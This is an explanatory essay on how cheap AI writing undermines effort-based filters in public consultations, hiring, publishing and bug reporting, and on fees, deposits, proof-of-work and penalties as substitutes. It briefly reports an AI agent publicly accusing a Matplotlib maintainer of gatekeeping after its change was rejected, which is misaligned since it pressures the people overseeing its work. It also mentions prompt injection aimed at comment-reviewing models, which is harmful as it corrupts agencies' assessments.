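Schmitz and colleagues collected several cases, including Japan's consultations on its Strategic Energy Plan, where comments became more numerous and more complex. Japan responded by blocking submissions based on their internet address, but senders can get around this by renting more addresses.

AI has also made it easier for residents to respond to British councils' consultations on local plans, which set out where new homes can go, and to object to individual developments. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* describes a British service that takes a resident's objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review.

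Like a US agency, a British council is supposed to weigh the reasons in objections rather than count them. But many councils pass a planning application to a committee of elected councillors once it has drawn enough objections. The number of objections can therefore determine who decides the application and how long that takes, even if every letter makes the same point.

### Do agencies already ignore mass campaigns?

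Federal agencies have dealt with mass comment campaigns for decades, mostly by setting the copies aside. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often publishes one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) found that the EPA received 121,798 comments on a recent rule about which waters federal law protects, and had posted 2,095. Forty-seven of the posted records each represented a whole campaign.

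Research suggests that mass comment campaigns rarely change a rule. Steven Balla and colleagues studied more than 1,000 campaigns aimed at the EPA and found that the agency was less responsive to them than to other comments. Holm and Goodwin looked at five energy and environmental proposals and found that individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while organisations sent enormous comments that seemed designed for "packing the record", or getting arguments on file for a later lawsuit. Other studies they cite find that organised groups have extensive influence, some of it before the comment period opens.

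For these reasons, some experts were calm about AI at first. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?*, Febrizio (2023) cited scholars who had concluded that mass campaigns were no crisis for regulators. Febrizio argued that the safeguards on Regulations.gov would be enough even if the supply of AI comments were unlimited, but left open whether AI could write comments varied enough to escape the tools that detect campaigns.

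Federal agencies' habit of ignoring copies protects their rules against form letters, including machine-written ones. It protects a body like the air district's board much less, because the board's members include elected politicians, who have good reason to care how many voters are angry. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told *Planning* that public engagement has relied on "some friction, some effort" to show that people care, and asked how a mayor could know what mattered to the public if AI reduced that effort to zero.

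Journalists also report how many comments a proposal receives, and until recently the official count was easy to fake without AI. Regulations.gov asked anyone who attached a file how many people the comment represented, and added the answer, up to 999,999, to the displayed total. When Marcum and Haddad tested this, one total went from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules, but the agency had posted only 164,654. A technical order about one model of Airbus aircraft showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. The website's operator removed the question in September 2026 but didn't correct the old totals.

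Ignoring copies also has a drawback, because someone who signs a form letter may care a great deal about the rule but have no time to write their own. AI could help such people say something the agency has to answer, for example by turning a worry about a child's asthma into a question about the agency's pollution estimates. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) acknowledges that AI tools might help people who are new to the process.

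### When every comment is different

Agencies keep the work manageable by grouping similar comments. One agency used a tool that reduced 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones, according to the White House. At five minutes per comment, this would cut reading time from 25,000 hours to 2,500.

The simplest tools compare wording. If two comments share most of their phrases, the software groups them, and an official reads one example from the group. A campaign can get around this by having AI rewrite its letter for each sender. Writing 20,000 versions of 500 words each would cost roughly $550 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, and much less with cheaper models. If an official needs five minutes to read a letter, 20,000 identical copies would take five minutes in total, but the rewritten versions would take almost 1,700 hours, or about a year of full-time work, if the tool treats each one as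 distinct.

Newer tools compare comments by meaning. They convert each comment into a list of numbers, and comments with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share no words. A federal pilot by the CDO Council, a group of agencies' chief data officers, used this kind of model to find duplicates and comments with similar meanings. Such a tool could group many of the 20,000 rewritten letters together.

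Grouping comments by meaning carries a legal risk. If 19,999 letters say that heat pumps are expensive and one of them adds that the agency used the wrong electricity price, that letter still looks like the rest, and an official who reads one example from the group will probably miss the point that needs an answer. Stricter matching would separate that letter, but also thousands of harmless variations that someone would then have to read.

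Neither type of tool helps when the arguments differ in substance. An AI model could read the proposal and its technical appendices and produce 200 separate objections to the data, the cost estimates and the legal basis. If staff have a 1% chance of overlooking any one significant argument, they have a 10% chance of overlooking at least one out of ten, and an 87% chance of overlooking at least one out of 200. This is the retry formula, where each try is an argument and a success is an argument the agency fails to answer. An oversight overturns a rule only if someone sues and the court agrees that the point mattered. Many machine-written objections would be too weak to need a reply, but staff would have to read them to find that out.

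Brookings' *Robotic Rulemaking* warns that this tactic could appeal to anyone who wants to slow an agency down. Holm and Goodwin's work shows that organisations with lawyers and engineers could already use it. AI makes it affordable for smaller groups, which could narrow the gap between them and large companies but also adds to the agency's work. Agencies need notice-and-comment to repeal most rules too, so people on any side of politics could use the tactic.

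Varied text also makes it harder to judge where opposition comes from. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analysed roughly 51,000 comments on the grant rules and found that 94% opposed the change. Since form letters made up only about 16% of the comments, it concluded that the opposition was overwhelmingly grassroots. That may well be right, but varied wording is weaker evidence that people wrote their own comments than it was ten years ago, because a campaign can now generate differently worded letters for a few cents each.

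### AI that reads the comments

Agencies had software to sort comments long before ChatGPT. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by topic. Language models can go further by listing every argument, noting which comments contain it and drafting replies. If they do this accurately, agencies will need less effort to handle comments, just as senders need less effort to write them, and 200 distinct objections will be much less of a threat.

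AEI's *AI Generated Regulation Not Ready for Prime Time Yet* (2025) was an early test of using AI for more than sorting comments. It gave Claude 3.5 a proposed rule on airline refunds and all the substantive comments, and asked it to draft the final rule. Regulations.gov had no way to download a rule's comments in bulk, so collecting and uploading them took manual work. Models have improved enormously since then, so the title's verdict is probably weak evidence of how well they draft rules today.

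The remaining objections are mostly about the people using the software. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights fears that officials could tell a model to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. In 2025, government staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in under 120 characters, whether research grants counted as diversity programs. Officials could ignore such comments without software, but they would have to open comments to find them. Commenters could also use prompt injection to make a model rate their arguments highly.

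Courts might also object. They review whether an agency reasoned from the evidence to its decision, and Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of a trade union federation, doubts that courts could do this if the agency can't explain how its software reached a result. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation addresses the reply that human officials, already attached to their own proposal, may not sincerely consider comments either, and argues that extensive use of AI could make this problem far worse. A model that only sorts comments and points officials to the originals would be easier to defend than one that also decides which arguments deserve a reply.

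### New laws on machine-written comments

After the air district case, California passed Senator Cabaldon's SB 1159. The final roll calls were 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026. According to a California Assembly analysis, "person" would not include AI systems, automated agents or robots when the public deals with government. The analysis also proposed amendments to protect people's own use of AI. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, arguing that it put up barriers to taking part without doing much about fraud. Their concern is fair, because the 20,000 emails carried people's names, and the district would still have had to find out which of those people had agreed to send them.

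Representative Clay Higgins introduced the Comment Integrity and Management Act, H.R. 9643, on July 13, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), the version that went before the House Oversight Committee, would require agencies to check "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment, to label mass comments, and to publish a policy on how they treat mass and computer-generated comments. The original bill would have let agencies post a single sample of a mass comment, as the EPA does, but the amended text omits this provision.

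The committee approved the bill on July 22. The vote was 24 Republicans in favour and 19 Democrats against, according to Legis1. In late November, PolicySoup's *H.R. 9643 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) still listed it at the committee stage, so it has not become law.

The tests agencies already use to check that a commenter is human would be a weak barrier. In late 2024, Regulations.gov used reCAPTCHA v2, which all seven commercial solving services in the test described earlier passed every time. At current prices, getting 20,000 comments past it would cost between $2 and $100. Identity checks would be harder to get around, but they would also discourage people who have reason to fear giving their names.

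The bill also defines a mass comment as part of an organised submission of "identical, or substantively identical" comments. Someone who asks a chatbot for 200 different objections and submits them by hand would pass the human check, and the objections wouldn't count as mass comments. They would still count as computer-generated, but an agency can apply its policy on computer-generated comments only if it can recognise them. The bill gives the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, two years to recommend how to do that.

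## What happens to hiring, publishing and bug reporting when effort no longer signals quality?

Employers read cover letters mostly to judge the writer, whereas a federal agency is supposed to judge a comment by its arguments. If AI makes every letter good, employers may get worse at choosing whom to hire, even if they have no more to read than before.

### How a signal separates strong candidates from weak ones

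The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of costly signals in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with education as his main example. Even a degree that taught nothing useful could help an employer choose between candidates, as long as weaker candidates found it harder to get.

A tailored cover letter can work the same way. Suppose 50 strong and 50 weak freelancers apply for 50 identical jobs, and each job is worth $60 to whoever gets it. A strong freelancer's work would be worth $100 to the employer, and a weak one's $40. Strong freelancers already understand the task, so they can write a tailored letter in 20 minutes, which costs them $10 at $30 an hour. Weak ones have to read up on the task first, which takes over two hours and costs $70.

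If the employer hires only people who send tailored letters, a strong freelancer will spend $10 on a letter to win a $60 job. A weak one would lose $10 even if hired. So only strong freelancers send tailored letters, and the employer gets $5,000 worth of work.

With AI, anyone can produce the letter for a few cents, so everyone sends one. The employer still receives 100 letters, but now has to pick at random and can expect work worth only $3,500.

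The signal depended on the letter costing some applicants $10 and others $70. If it cost everyone $20, everyone would send one, since each would have an even chance of a $60 job. If it cost everyone $70, nobody would. Either way, the employer would learn nothing from the letters.

Hiring more readers or capping applications, as the US National Institutes of Health did, can relieve overload, but neither helps an employer tell equally polished letters apart.

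### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used an AI model to score how closely proposals engaged with the job description. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

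Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who spent longer on an application tended to send more tailored proposals and were also more likely to complete the job successfully. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on an application on average, so even a small effort can be informative.

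After ChatGPT was released, employers became much less willing to pay more for workers who tailored their proposals to the job, and tailoring no longer predicted who would complete it. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to come from workers who had spent less time on them. The average job also attracted 63 applications, up from 29.

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT to separate the effect of the lost signal from everything else that had changed. They then simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had to choose mostly on price. Reputation and other visible characteristics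 couldn't replace the lost signal, because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The total value created in the market fell by 1%, so the main effect was on who got the work.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same platform after April 2023, when it gave some paying members a tool that wrote their cover letters. They analysed over 5 million letters for more than 100,000 jobs. Workers who used the tool sent letters that were much more tailored, and those who had tailored their letters least before gained the most.

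The correlation between tailoring and callbacks then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which applicants had used it.

Employers relied more on track records, and the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. This reliance probably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion over the following five months. This doesn't rule out the simulated result, because employers can fill the same number of jobs with different people. But if employers had been choosing much worse workers, we might expect fewer completed jobs. The damage may therefore have been smaller than in a simulation where the signal disappears entirely.

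Effort spent editing the AI's draft may still have helped workers get offers, though most sent the draft with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average chance for an AI-assisted application.

### Who gains most from AI's help?

AI doesn't have to make a signal less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of a pitch as

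quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

If AI improves non-experts' pitches more than experts', the pitches become closer in quality and harder to rank, whereas a much larger improvement for experts widens the gap and makes ranking easier.

Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. Each writer pitched themselves in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Job candidates wrote about data science and management consulting, and entrepreneurs wrote about retail and education. Evaluators who knew the field then estimated how likely each writer was to have experience in it.

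ChatGPT made the pitches better and increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9%. Evaluators also became 6–9% more interested in costlier evidence, such as a background check. They knew when a writer had used ChatGPT, so the extra errors didn't come from having to guess. Real employers usually don't know whether an applicant used it, which could make their errors larger.

The result reversed among writers from non-English-speaking countries. Experts gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts did, and evaluators became more accurate. One possible reason is that someone who has worked in education for years knows the field's English terms and can use them to guide ChatGPT to a better pitch. Newer models need less guidance, so this advantage may have shrunk since 2023.

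### What employers can look at instead

An employer who no longer trusts letters could interview everyone, but 63 interviews for a $100 job would cost far more than the job. Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy (2026) call this the evaluation bottleneck. In Qian and Yu's theory (*Screening AI-equipped applicants*, 2026), a firm puts more weight on experience as written applications become less informative, and may turn away inexperienced people who would have done the job well. A fairly cheap test before the full evaluation can give those people another chance.

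Qian and Yu ask what an employer should do without adding a test. In their model, the employer can see each applicant's work history but needs a letter, or something similar, to learn about other qualities. Applicants differ in how easily they can embellish the letter. As these differences grow, the best policy approaches hiring on work history alone. They prove this for every possible hiring rule, including ones that hire partly by lottery.

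One proposal uses the value that letters still have by splitting hiring into two tracks. The employer hires people with strong records without asking for a letter, and lets some of the others qualify through a demanding written application. This keeps a route open for people whose records understate their ability.

The proof assumes that, among applicants with similar records, skill at embellishing is unrelated to skill at the job. Cowgill and colleagues' results suggest this isn't always true. If better workers also benefit more from AI, letters may keep more of their value than Qian and Yu predict.

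Employers can also ask for evidence that AI is less able to produce, such as a supervised work trial (Vaccari, 2026, *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*). This is close to a hard limit, since a weak candidate can't pass by generating another thousand drafts. But somebody has to supervise each trial, which restricts how many an employer can offer.

Banning AI from the trial may also test for the wrong skills if people will use it in the job. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, mention a Google pilot in which candidates fix broken code with an AI assistant and interviewers judge how well they check its answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that tests can still separate candidates if they depend enough on creative judgment rather than routine work. They examined nearly 1,500 programs from data-science contests held before ChatGPT and found that stronger contestants used roughly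 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of routine ones. In their model, though, screening collapses once AI does the rest of the task so well that candidates put less effort into the creative part, so employers would have to keep redesigning the test.

A portfolio or practice record may also hide differences in skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site. Practice that looked AI-assisted was associated with slower improvement among users who had never reached the major supervised contests, which ban AI, but there was no clear link among users who had reached them. One interpretation is that some people use AI to learn while others let it do the work. Their practice records can look alike, but their results in a supervised contest could show the difference.

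### Was the effort worth anything?

In the freelancer example, the 50 strong applicants spent $500 worth of time on letters. AI saves nearly all of that, but the employer loses $1,500 worth of work by hiring the wrong people, so the signal was worth its cost.

Suppose instead that there is enough work for all 100 freelancers, and the employer uses the letters only to decide who gets $100 and who gets $40. A tailored letter is still worth $60 to its writer, so the strong freelancers write one and the weak ones don't. But the same people do the same work either way, and the $500 of effort only changes how they share the money. Losing this signal leaves the group better off overall, though the strong freelancers are worse off.

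Employers may have little reason to drop a wasteful application requirement, because applicants do the extra work. Qian and Yu construct a case in which an employer hires exactly the same people with or without a demanding written application, but applicants who have to write one put in effort worth nearly as much as the job itself.

AI can also increase the effort wasted on applications. In Vaccari's model, AI lets weaker candidates imitate a good application with less effort, so stronger candidates may have to produce a much more impressive one to stand out. The extra work can outweigh the time AI saves, even if the employer judges everyone correctly. A freelancer who once sent a tailored letter might now have to send a working prototype.

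### Stories and papers

Publishers of stories and research papers also relied on the effort of writing to limit how many submissions they received. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* was one of the first to lose that limit. By February 20, 2023, it had received about 700 stories written by people that month and about 500 written by machines, and it closed to submissions.

The machine-written stories were bad and usually easy to recognise. But the magazine paid 12 cents a word, or $600 for a 5,000-word story. If generating and sending a story costs 25 cents, it is worth trying for anyone who thinks the chance of success is better than one in 2,400. Online guides to making money with AI encouraged people to try, and form rejections did little to discourage them. The magazine banned people who sent such stories and reopened the next month with software to help identify suspicious submissions.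 Machine-written stories kept coming, so the closure had mainly delayed the problem.

arXiv, a free online archive of research papers, had a similar problem with surveys of existing research. These used to take an expert months, but AI could write something that looked like one in minutes. By October 2025, the archive's computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and its moderators, who are volunteers, found that most were little more than annotated bibliographies. It stopped accepting review and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review.

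This spares arXiv's moderators from judging these papers, and nobody can get past the rule by rewriting a paper and resubmitting it. But the work of reading them moves to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are also mostly volunteers. Researchers with a timely argument may have to wait months to post it, and the rule doesn't cover machine-written papers that claim new results.

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*, which have risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release. Most of the increase came from AI-generated text of lower quality than human writing, according to the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III*. Editors rejected the great majority of AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, and rarely invited authors to revise and resubmit them.

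These editors can evidently still recognise weak papers, so their main problem is overload. If the journal used to get 100 papers and now gets 142, and editors reject all of the extra 42, reviewers have no more work than before, but editors have 42% more to read. This conclusion may be too optimistic, because the detectors used to identify AI-written papers are imperfect. They are more likely to miss a good paper written with AI than a weak one, which would make AI-written papers look worse than they are.

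Reviewers use AI too, and over 30% of the journal's reviews showed some sign of it. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* quotes one of the study's researchers, who argues that journals should design a new system from scratch instead of continuing to adjust peer review. For now, editors are containing the flood of submissions by rejecting papers, but this hasn't reduced the number they receive.

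### From fake bugs to too many real ones

Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, including curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet that has perhaps 30 billion installations. The project used to pay for reports of security flaws. Finding and explaining a flaw took skill, so a detailed report was usually worth reading. AI then made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from over 15% to below 5% in 2025.

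curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained loudly about this "AI slop", and the project threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who sent worthless reports. But Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to Tsai in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, so AI use alone was a poor reason to reject a report.

On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying rewards. Eleven days later, Stenberg wrote that reports had fallen, although some slop still arrived. He said it was too early to explain the drop because the project had also left HackerOne, the platform it had used to receive reports.

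In March, curl went back to HackerOne but no longer offered rewards, and the reports improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the April post that named this new period, has a section headed "No more AI slop". According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15–16%, even though nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance.

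Ending the rewards probably helped, since it removed one reason to send junk, but it doesn't explain why so many good reports appeared. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credits better AI tools and says countless other projects saw the same change. More than twenty confirmed it in Stenberg's informal poll.

Better security reports increased curl's workload. According to a post by Stenberg that Willison quotes, by May the project was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports were long and detailed, and Stenberg was working more than ever.

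Suppose a project received 100 reports last year, 5% of them real, and gets 200 this year, 15% of them real. It now has 30 vulnerabilities to fix instead of five, and 170 other reports to rule out instead of 95. Some of those 170 will still describe ordinary bugs that need attention. In a collaboration with OpenAI, a security engineer spent a week examining curl's code and gave the project a list of 22 issues. By June 12, Stenberg was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

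Stenberg now complains about capacity. Very few people who report a flaw help to fix it, and attackers can use the same tools to find flaws before the curl project has fixed them. Users may still be better off, because the project can only fix the flaws it knows about.

At Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts, the effort of making one small change was meant to teach a newcomer. The maintainers could have made the change themselves but had set it aside for a beginner. In February 2026, an AI agent submitted the change, which was meant to make the code run faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the task was reserved for newcomers and the project required a human who understood the contribution. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping, and later apologised. The project did not accept the change.

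## Can fees, penalties or automated reading replace effort?

An institution that can no longer rely on effort to limit submissions could charge a fee for each one or require the sender to use computing power to submit it. It could also punish abuse, or let AI do so much of the reading that volume matters less.

| Substitute | Does it bind an agent's owner? | Whom might it exclude? | What does the institution pay for? |
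|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Yes, on every attempt | People short of money | Collecting payments, checking waivers |
| Refundable deposit | Yes, mostly on weak attempts | People who can't spare the cash while they wait | Holding the money, deciding who loses it |
| Computing puzzle | Only at very high volume | People with slow devices | Almost nothing |
| Penalty | Only if someone can identify them | Honest people afraid of making a mistake | Investigations and hearings |
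| Automated reading | No, but each attempt is cheaper to handle | People whose case the software misjudges | Software, checks and appeals |

### Why a fee works against an agent

A fee can deter an AI agent's owner, who has to pay it. The fee is part of *c*, the cost per attempt, and it doesn't fall when computing gets cheaper. In the first section's example, an agent's 300 attempts to pass a check would cost $15. A $5 fee per attempt would raise that to $1,515.

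Replacing a long form with a $50 fee would shift the burden toward poorer people. High earners lose more income in the time it takes to fill in the form, but everyone pays the same fee, and poorer people will miss the money more.

### Britain's employment tribunal fees

Employment tribunals hear British workers' claims about matters such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. Claiming was free until July 2013, when the government introduced fees, partly to deter weak claims. Taking a claim through to a hearing then cost £390 for simple disputes, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for most others.

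The government's forecasts assumed that the first instalment of employment tribunal fees would deter between 1.6% and 12.5% of claimants, according to Ford (2018), in *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law*. Individual claims actually fell by about 67% and group claims by about 72%. Ford was a barrister on the side opposing the fees, but the figures come from official statistics.

Some of the missing claimants had settled. The Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017) reports that people took more than 92,000 disputes to a free conciliation service in 2015–16, and that conciliation helped up to 48% of them avoid a tribunal. The review also estimated that between 3,000 and 8,000 people didn't settle and said they didn't claim because they couldn't afford the fee. The ministry suggested that some of them might have been able to cut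 other spending, or might not have known about fee waivers. It accepted that fees discouraged claims, but saw no conclusive evidence that fees prevented any.

The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously found them unlawful in *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* (2017). The judges described the fall in claims as "so sharp, so substantial, and so sustained" (quoted in *Unison, Regina (on The Application of) v Lord Chancellor*), and thought it was itself evidence that many people couldn't afford to pay.

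The judges also held that a fee can deny access to justice even to people who can afford it, if it makes claiming irrational. Suppose an employer owes a worker £500, the worker has an 80% chance of winning, and the employer must refund the worker's £390 fee if it loses. Ford cites research in which only about half of successful claimants received their award. If the other half get nothing, the worker pays £390 and gets back £356 on average (0.8 × 0.5 × £890), so even this strong claim isn't worth bringing.

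Claims for small sums fell more than claims for large ones, as the rule p × V > c predicts. Under that rule, a £390 fee keeps out a £400 wage claim with a 95% chance of success, while a £20,000 discrimination claim with a 10% chance is still worth bringing for a £1,200 fee. The fees were much better at excluding small claims than weak ones, and Salter and Bryden (2017) note that the statistics don't support the argument that the fees filtered out weak cases.

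In the first two full months after the ruling, individual claims were about double their average for the previous year. This suggests that conciliation alone didn't explain the earlier fall. The fees had covered just under a fifth of the tribunals' costs, and refunding them was expected to cost the government £33 million.

In 2024, the government consulted on a flat £55 fee, with waivers for people on low incomes. It ruled the idea out in October 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *'A basic right'* (2025), and the Law Gazette quotes the justice secretary promising that claims will stay free. A £55 fee would have kept out far fewer small claims than the old fees did, but filing hundreds of claims would still have been expensive.

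### Australia's fee for information requests

In September 2025, Australia's government proposed reintroducing the fees for freedom-of-information requests that it had abolished in 2010. The bill didn't set an amount. States and territories with such fees charge about A$30–58, according to a Parliament of Australia briefing. Requests for one's own personal information would have stayed free, and people in financial hardship could have applied for a waiver.

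The fee would have raised little money. In 2023–24, public servants spent over a million hours and A$86.2 million on 34,706 requests, or about A$2,500 per request. Of these, 72% were for personal information. Charging A$50 for the rest would have brought in less than A$500,000, so the fee could have made a difference only by deterring requests.

A fee of A$50 per request might have deterred the wrong requesters. *Key issues*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee report, cites the Australian Lawyers Alliance's argument that hostile governments and big businesses would easily pay it. A small news outlet that makes 100 requests a year would have to pay A$5,000.

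The fee might also not have applied to the government's best-documented example of automation, in which the online safety regulator received nearly 600 requests in a short time from an automated web form. The Free Speech Union, which launched the form, said it helped people obtain documents about their own name or social media account, and such requests would probably have been exempt.

Officials told the committee that some agencies were receiving long and confusing requests written with AI. But SBS's *Government's controversial freedom of information reforms dropped after broad opposition* reports that departments couldn't produce evidence of AI bots using the system for harmful purposes.

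The government dropped the bill in March 2026 because it lacked the votes in the Senate, and the Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) page lists it as "Not Proceeding". The finance minister promised to bring reforms back. Critics have since turned to other charges. In *FOI. Train wreck. Who has $20k to pay for public information?*, Patrick (2026), a former senator, describes one dispute and complains that the cost was still A$20,000 after the government reduced it. In October, The Point's *‘Financial coercion’* reported that minor-party and independent members of parliament wanted to stop the government from using legal costs to deter requests.

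### A deposit that successful claimants get back

A refundable deposit costs people with strong claims less than people with weak ones. Suppose the airline from the first section takes a deposit *D* with each claim and returns it if the claim succeeds. A claimant loses the deposit with chance 1 − p, so a claim is worth filing when

p × V > c + (1 − p) × D

which is the same as

p > (c + D) / (V + D)

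Before agents, the $200 claim was worth filing only if its chance of success was above 30%. With an agent that costs 50 cents, an $85 deposit, refunded if the claim succeeds, restores that threshold (85.5/285 = 30%). A nonrefundable fee of $59.50 would also restore it, but strong claimants do much better with the deposit because they are likely to get it back.

| Chance of success | Average gain with a $59.50 fee | Average gain with an $85 deposit |
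|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$40 | −$57 |
| 30% | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $60 | $85.50 |
| 90% | $120 | $171 |

The fee column also shows what claimants gained when they had to do two hours of work. On these figures, people with good claims are better off with a deposit than they were before AI.

But a passenger with only $40 in the bank can't pay the $85 deposit, however good the claim. Another might have the money but need it for rent, and be unwilling to risk it on a 60% chance. Slow decisions make this worse. If Hesse's social courts took deposits, an ordinary claimant would go without the money for almost two years.

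Waivers can help, but applying for one takes more paperwork. The Ministry of Justice found that few people knew about the tribunal waivers, and that those who applied had trouble following the procedure. An agent could help people apply, but it could just as easily file false applications for people who can afford to pay. Someone would then have to check applicants' incomes.

If the airline keeps the deposit when it refuses a claim, it also has a reason to refuse good claims, so somebody else should hold the deposit or decide the claim. Even then, *p* is the chance that the decision-maker agrees with the claimant, and a claimant who is right may still lose.

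Employment tribunals already use a narrower version, in which a judge can require a deposit of up to £1,000 before a claimant may continue with an argument that has little reasonable prospect of success. Most claimants never have to pay, but a judge has to look at the claim before ordering a deposit, so this does little to reduce the work of reading large numbers of new claims.

### Paying with computing power

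In *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor suggested requiring computing time instead of money to send an email. The sender's computer would have to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message. One puzzle they suggested was finding a square root modulo a large prime number, which takes much more work than checking the answer, because the recipient's computer only has to square it. The puzzle can depend on the message and the recipient, so a spammer can't reuse a solution. Schemes like this are now called *proof-of-work*.

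If each email requires a puzzle that takes a computer ten seconds, the computer can send at most 8,640 emails a day. Someone who writes 20 emails a day uses just over three minutes of computing time, and can do something else while the computer works.

Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in their 2004 paper, *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work*, that spammers could solve the puzzles on other people's hacked computers. They calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to stop spam anyway. Data from a large internet provider showed that, at that difficulty, a significant number of legitimate senders couldn't have sent as much email as they did.

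Website owners have since revived the idea against crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Anubis, a free tool released in 2025, makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before showing the site. Cloudflare's Turnstile, described earlier, does something similar as one of several checks.

These puzzles add very little cost to each attempt, so the cost matters only at high volume. If a processor core rents for three cents an hour, ten seconds of work costs less than a hundredth of a cent. A million emails would cost $83, which is too much for a spammer who expects to earn $50 from them. But a person whose airline claim is worth $20 on average wouldn't notice the cost. To make that claim unprofitable, the airline would need a puzzle that kept the core busy for 28 days, and an honest passenger's laptop would have to solve it too.

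The cost of solving puzzles may be too small to deter even crawlers. If a puzzle takes half a second and a crawler solves a new one for each of 10 million pages, the computing costs about $42, which an AI company can easily afford. Much of the protection from a tool like Anubis probably comes from stopping simple crawlers that can't run the puzzle.

Proof-of-work is inexpensive for the website to run, and users don't have to enter a card number. But it favours people with fast computers. A puzzle that a rented server solves in half a second may take much longer on an old phone.

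### Penalties need a name

Unlike a fee, a penalty costs honest people nothing if the institution applies it correctly. But the institution has to know whom to penalise.

In the airline example, a one-in-20 chance of a $500 fine made false claims unprofitable. If the airline can trace only half of the people it catches, the average fine per false claim falls from $25 to $12.50, and a false claim worth $20 becomes profitable again. An agent that can open accounts under false names therefore weakens the penalty even if the airline is just as good at spotting false claims.

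Courts can penalise people more easily than most institutions can, because people who sue usually have to give their names. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers can also lose their licence to practise, so they have good reason to check their citations. Someone without a lawyer may trust the chatbot and not know how to check. A fine may punish that person for an honest mistake, and fear of being fined may keep others from suing.

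Courts can also restrict people who keep bringing hopeless cases. In California, for example, a court can declare someone a vexatious litigant if they have lost at least five cases in seven years while representing themselves. It can then require them to get a judge's permission before filing another. Someone whose agent can write a complaint in seconds still needs that permission, but the order doesn't restrict 1,000 other people who each file one weak case.

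This approach is much less effective when requests can be anonymous. Australia's information commissioner can declare a person a vexatious applicant, but only if the agency first shows that the requests came from that person. Officials told the Parliament of Australia that they often can't show this. The abandoned bill would have required applicants to give their full name, though giving a false one would not have counted as the crime of supplying misleading information. Journalists' organisations objected that whistleblowers use anonymous requests to expose wrongdoing.

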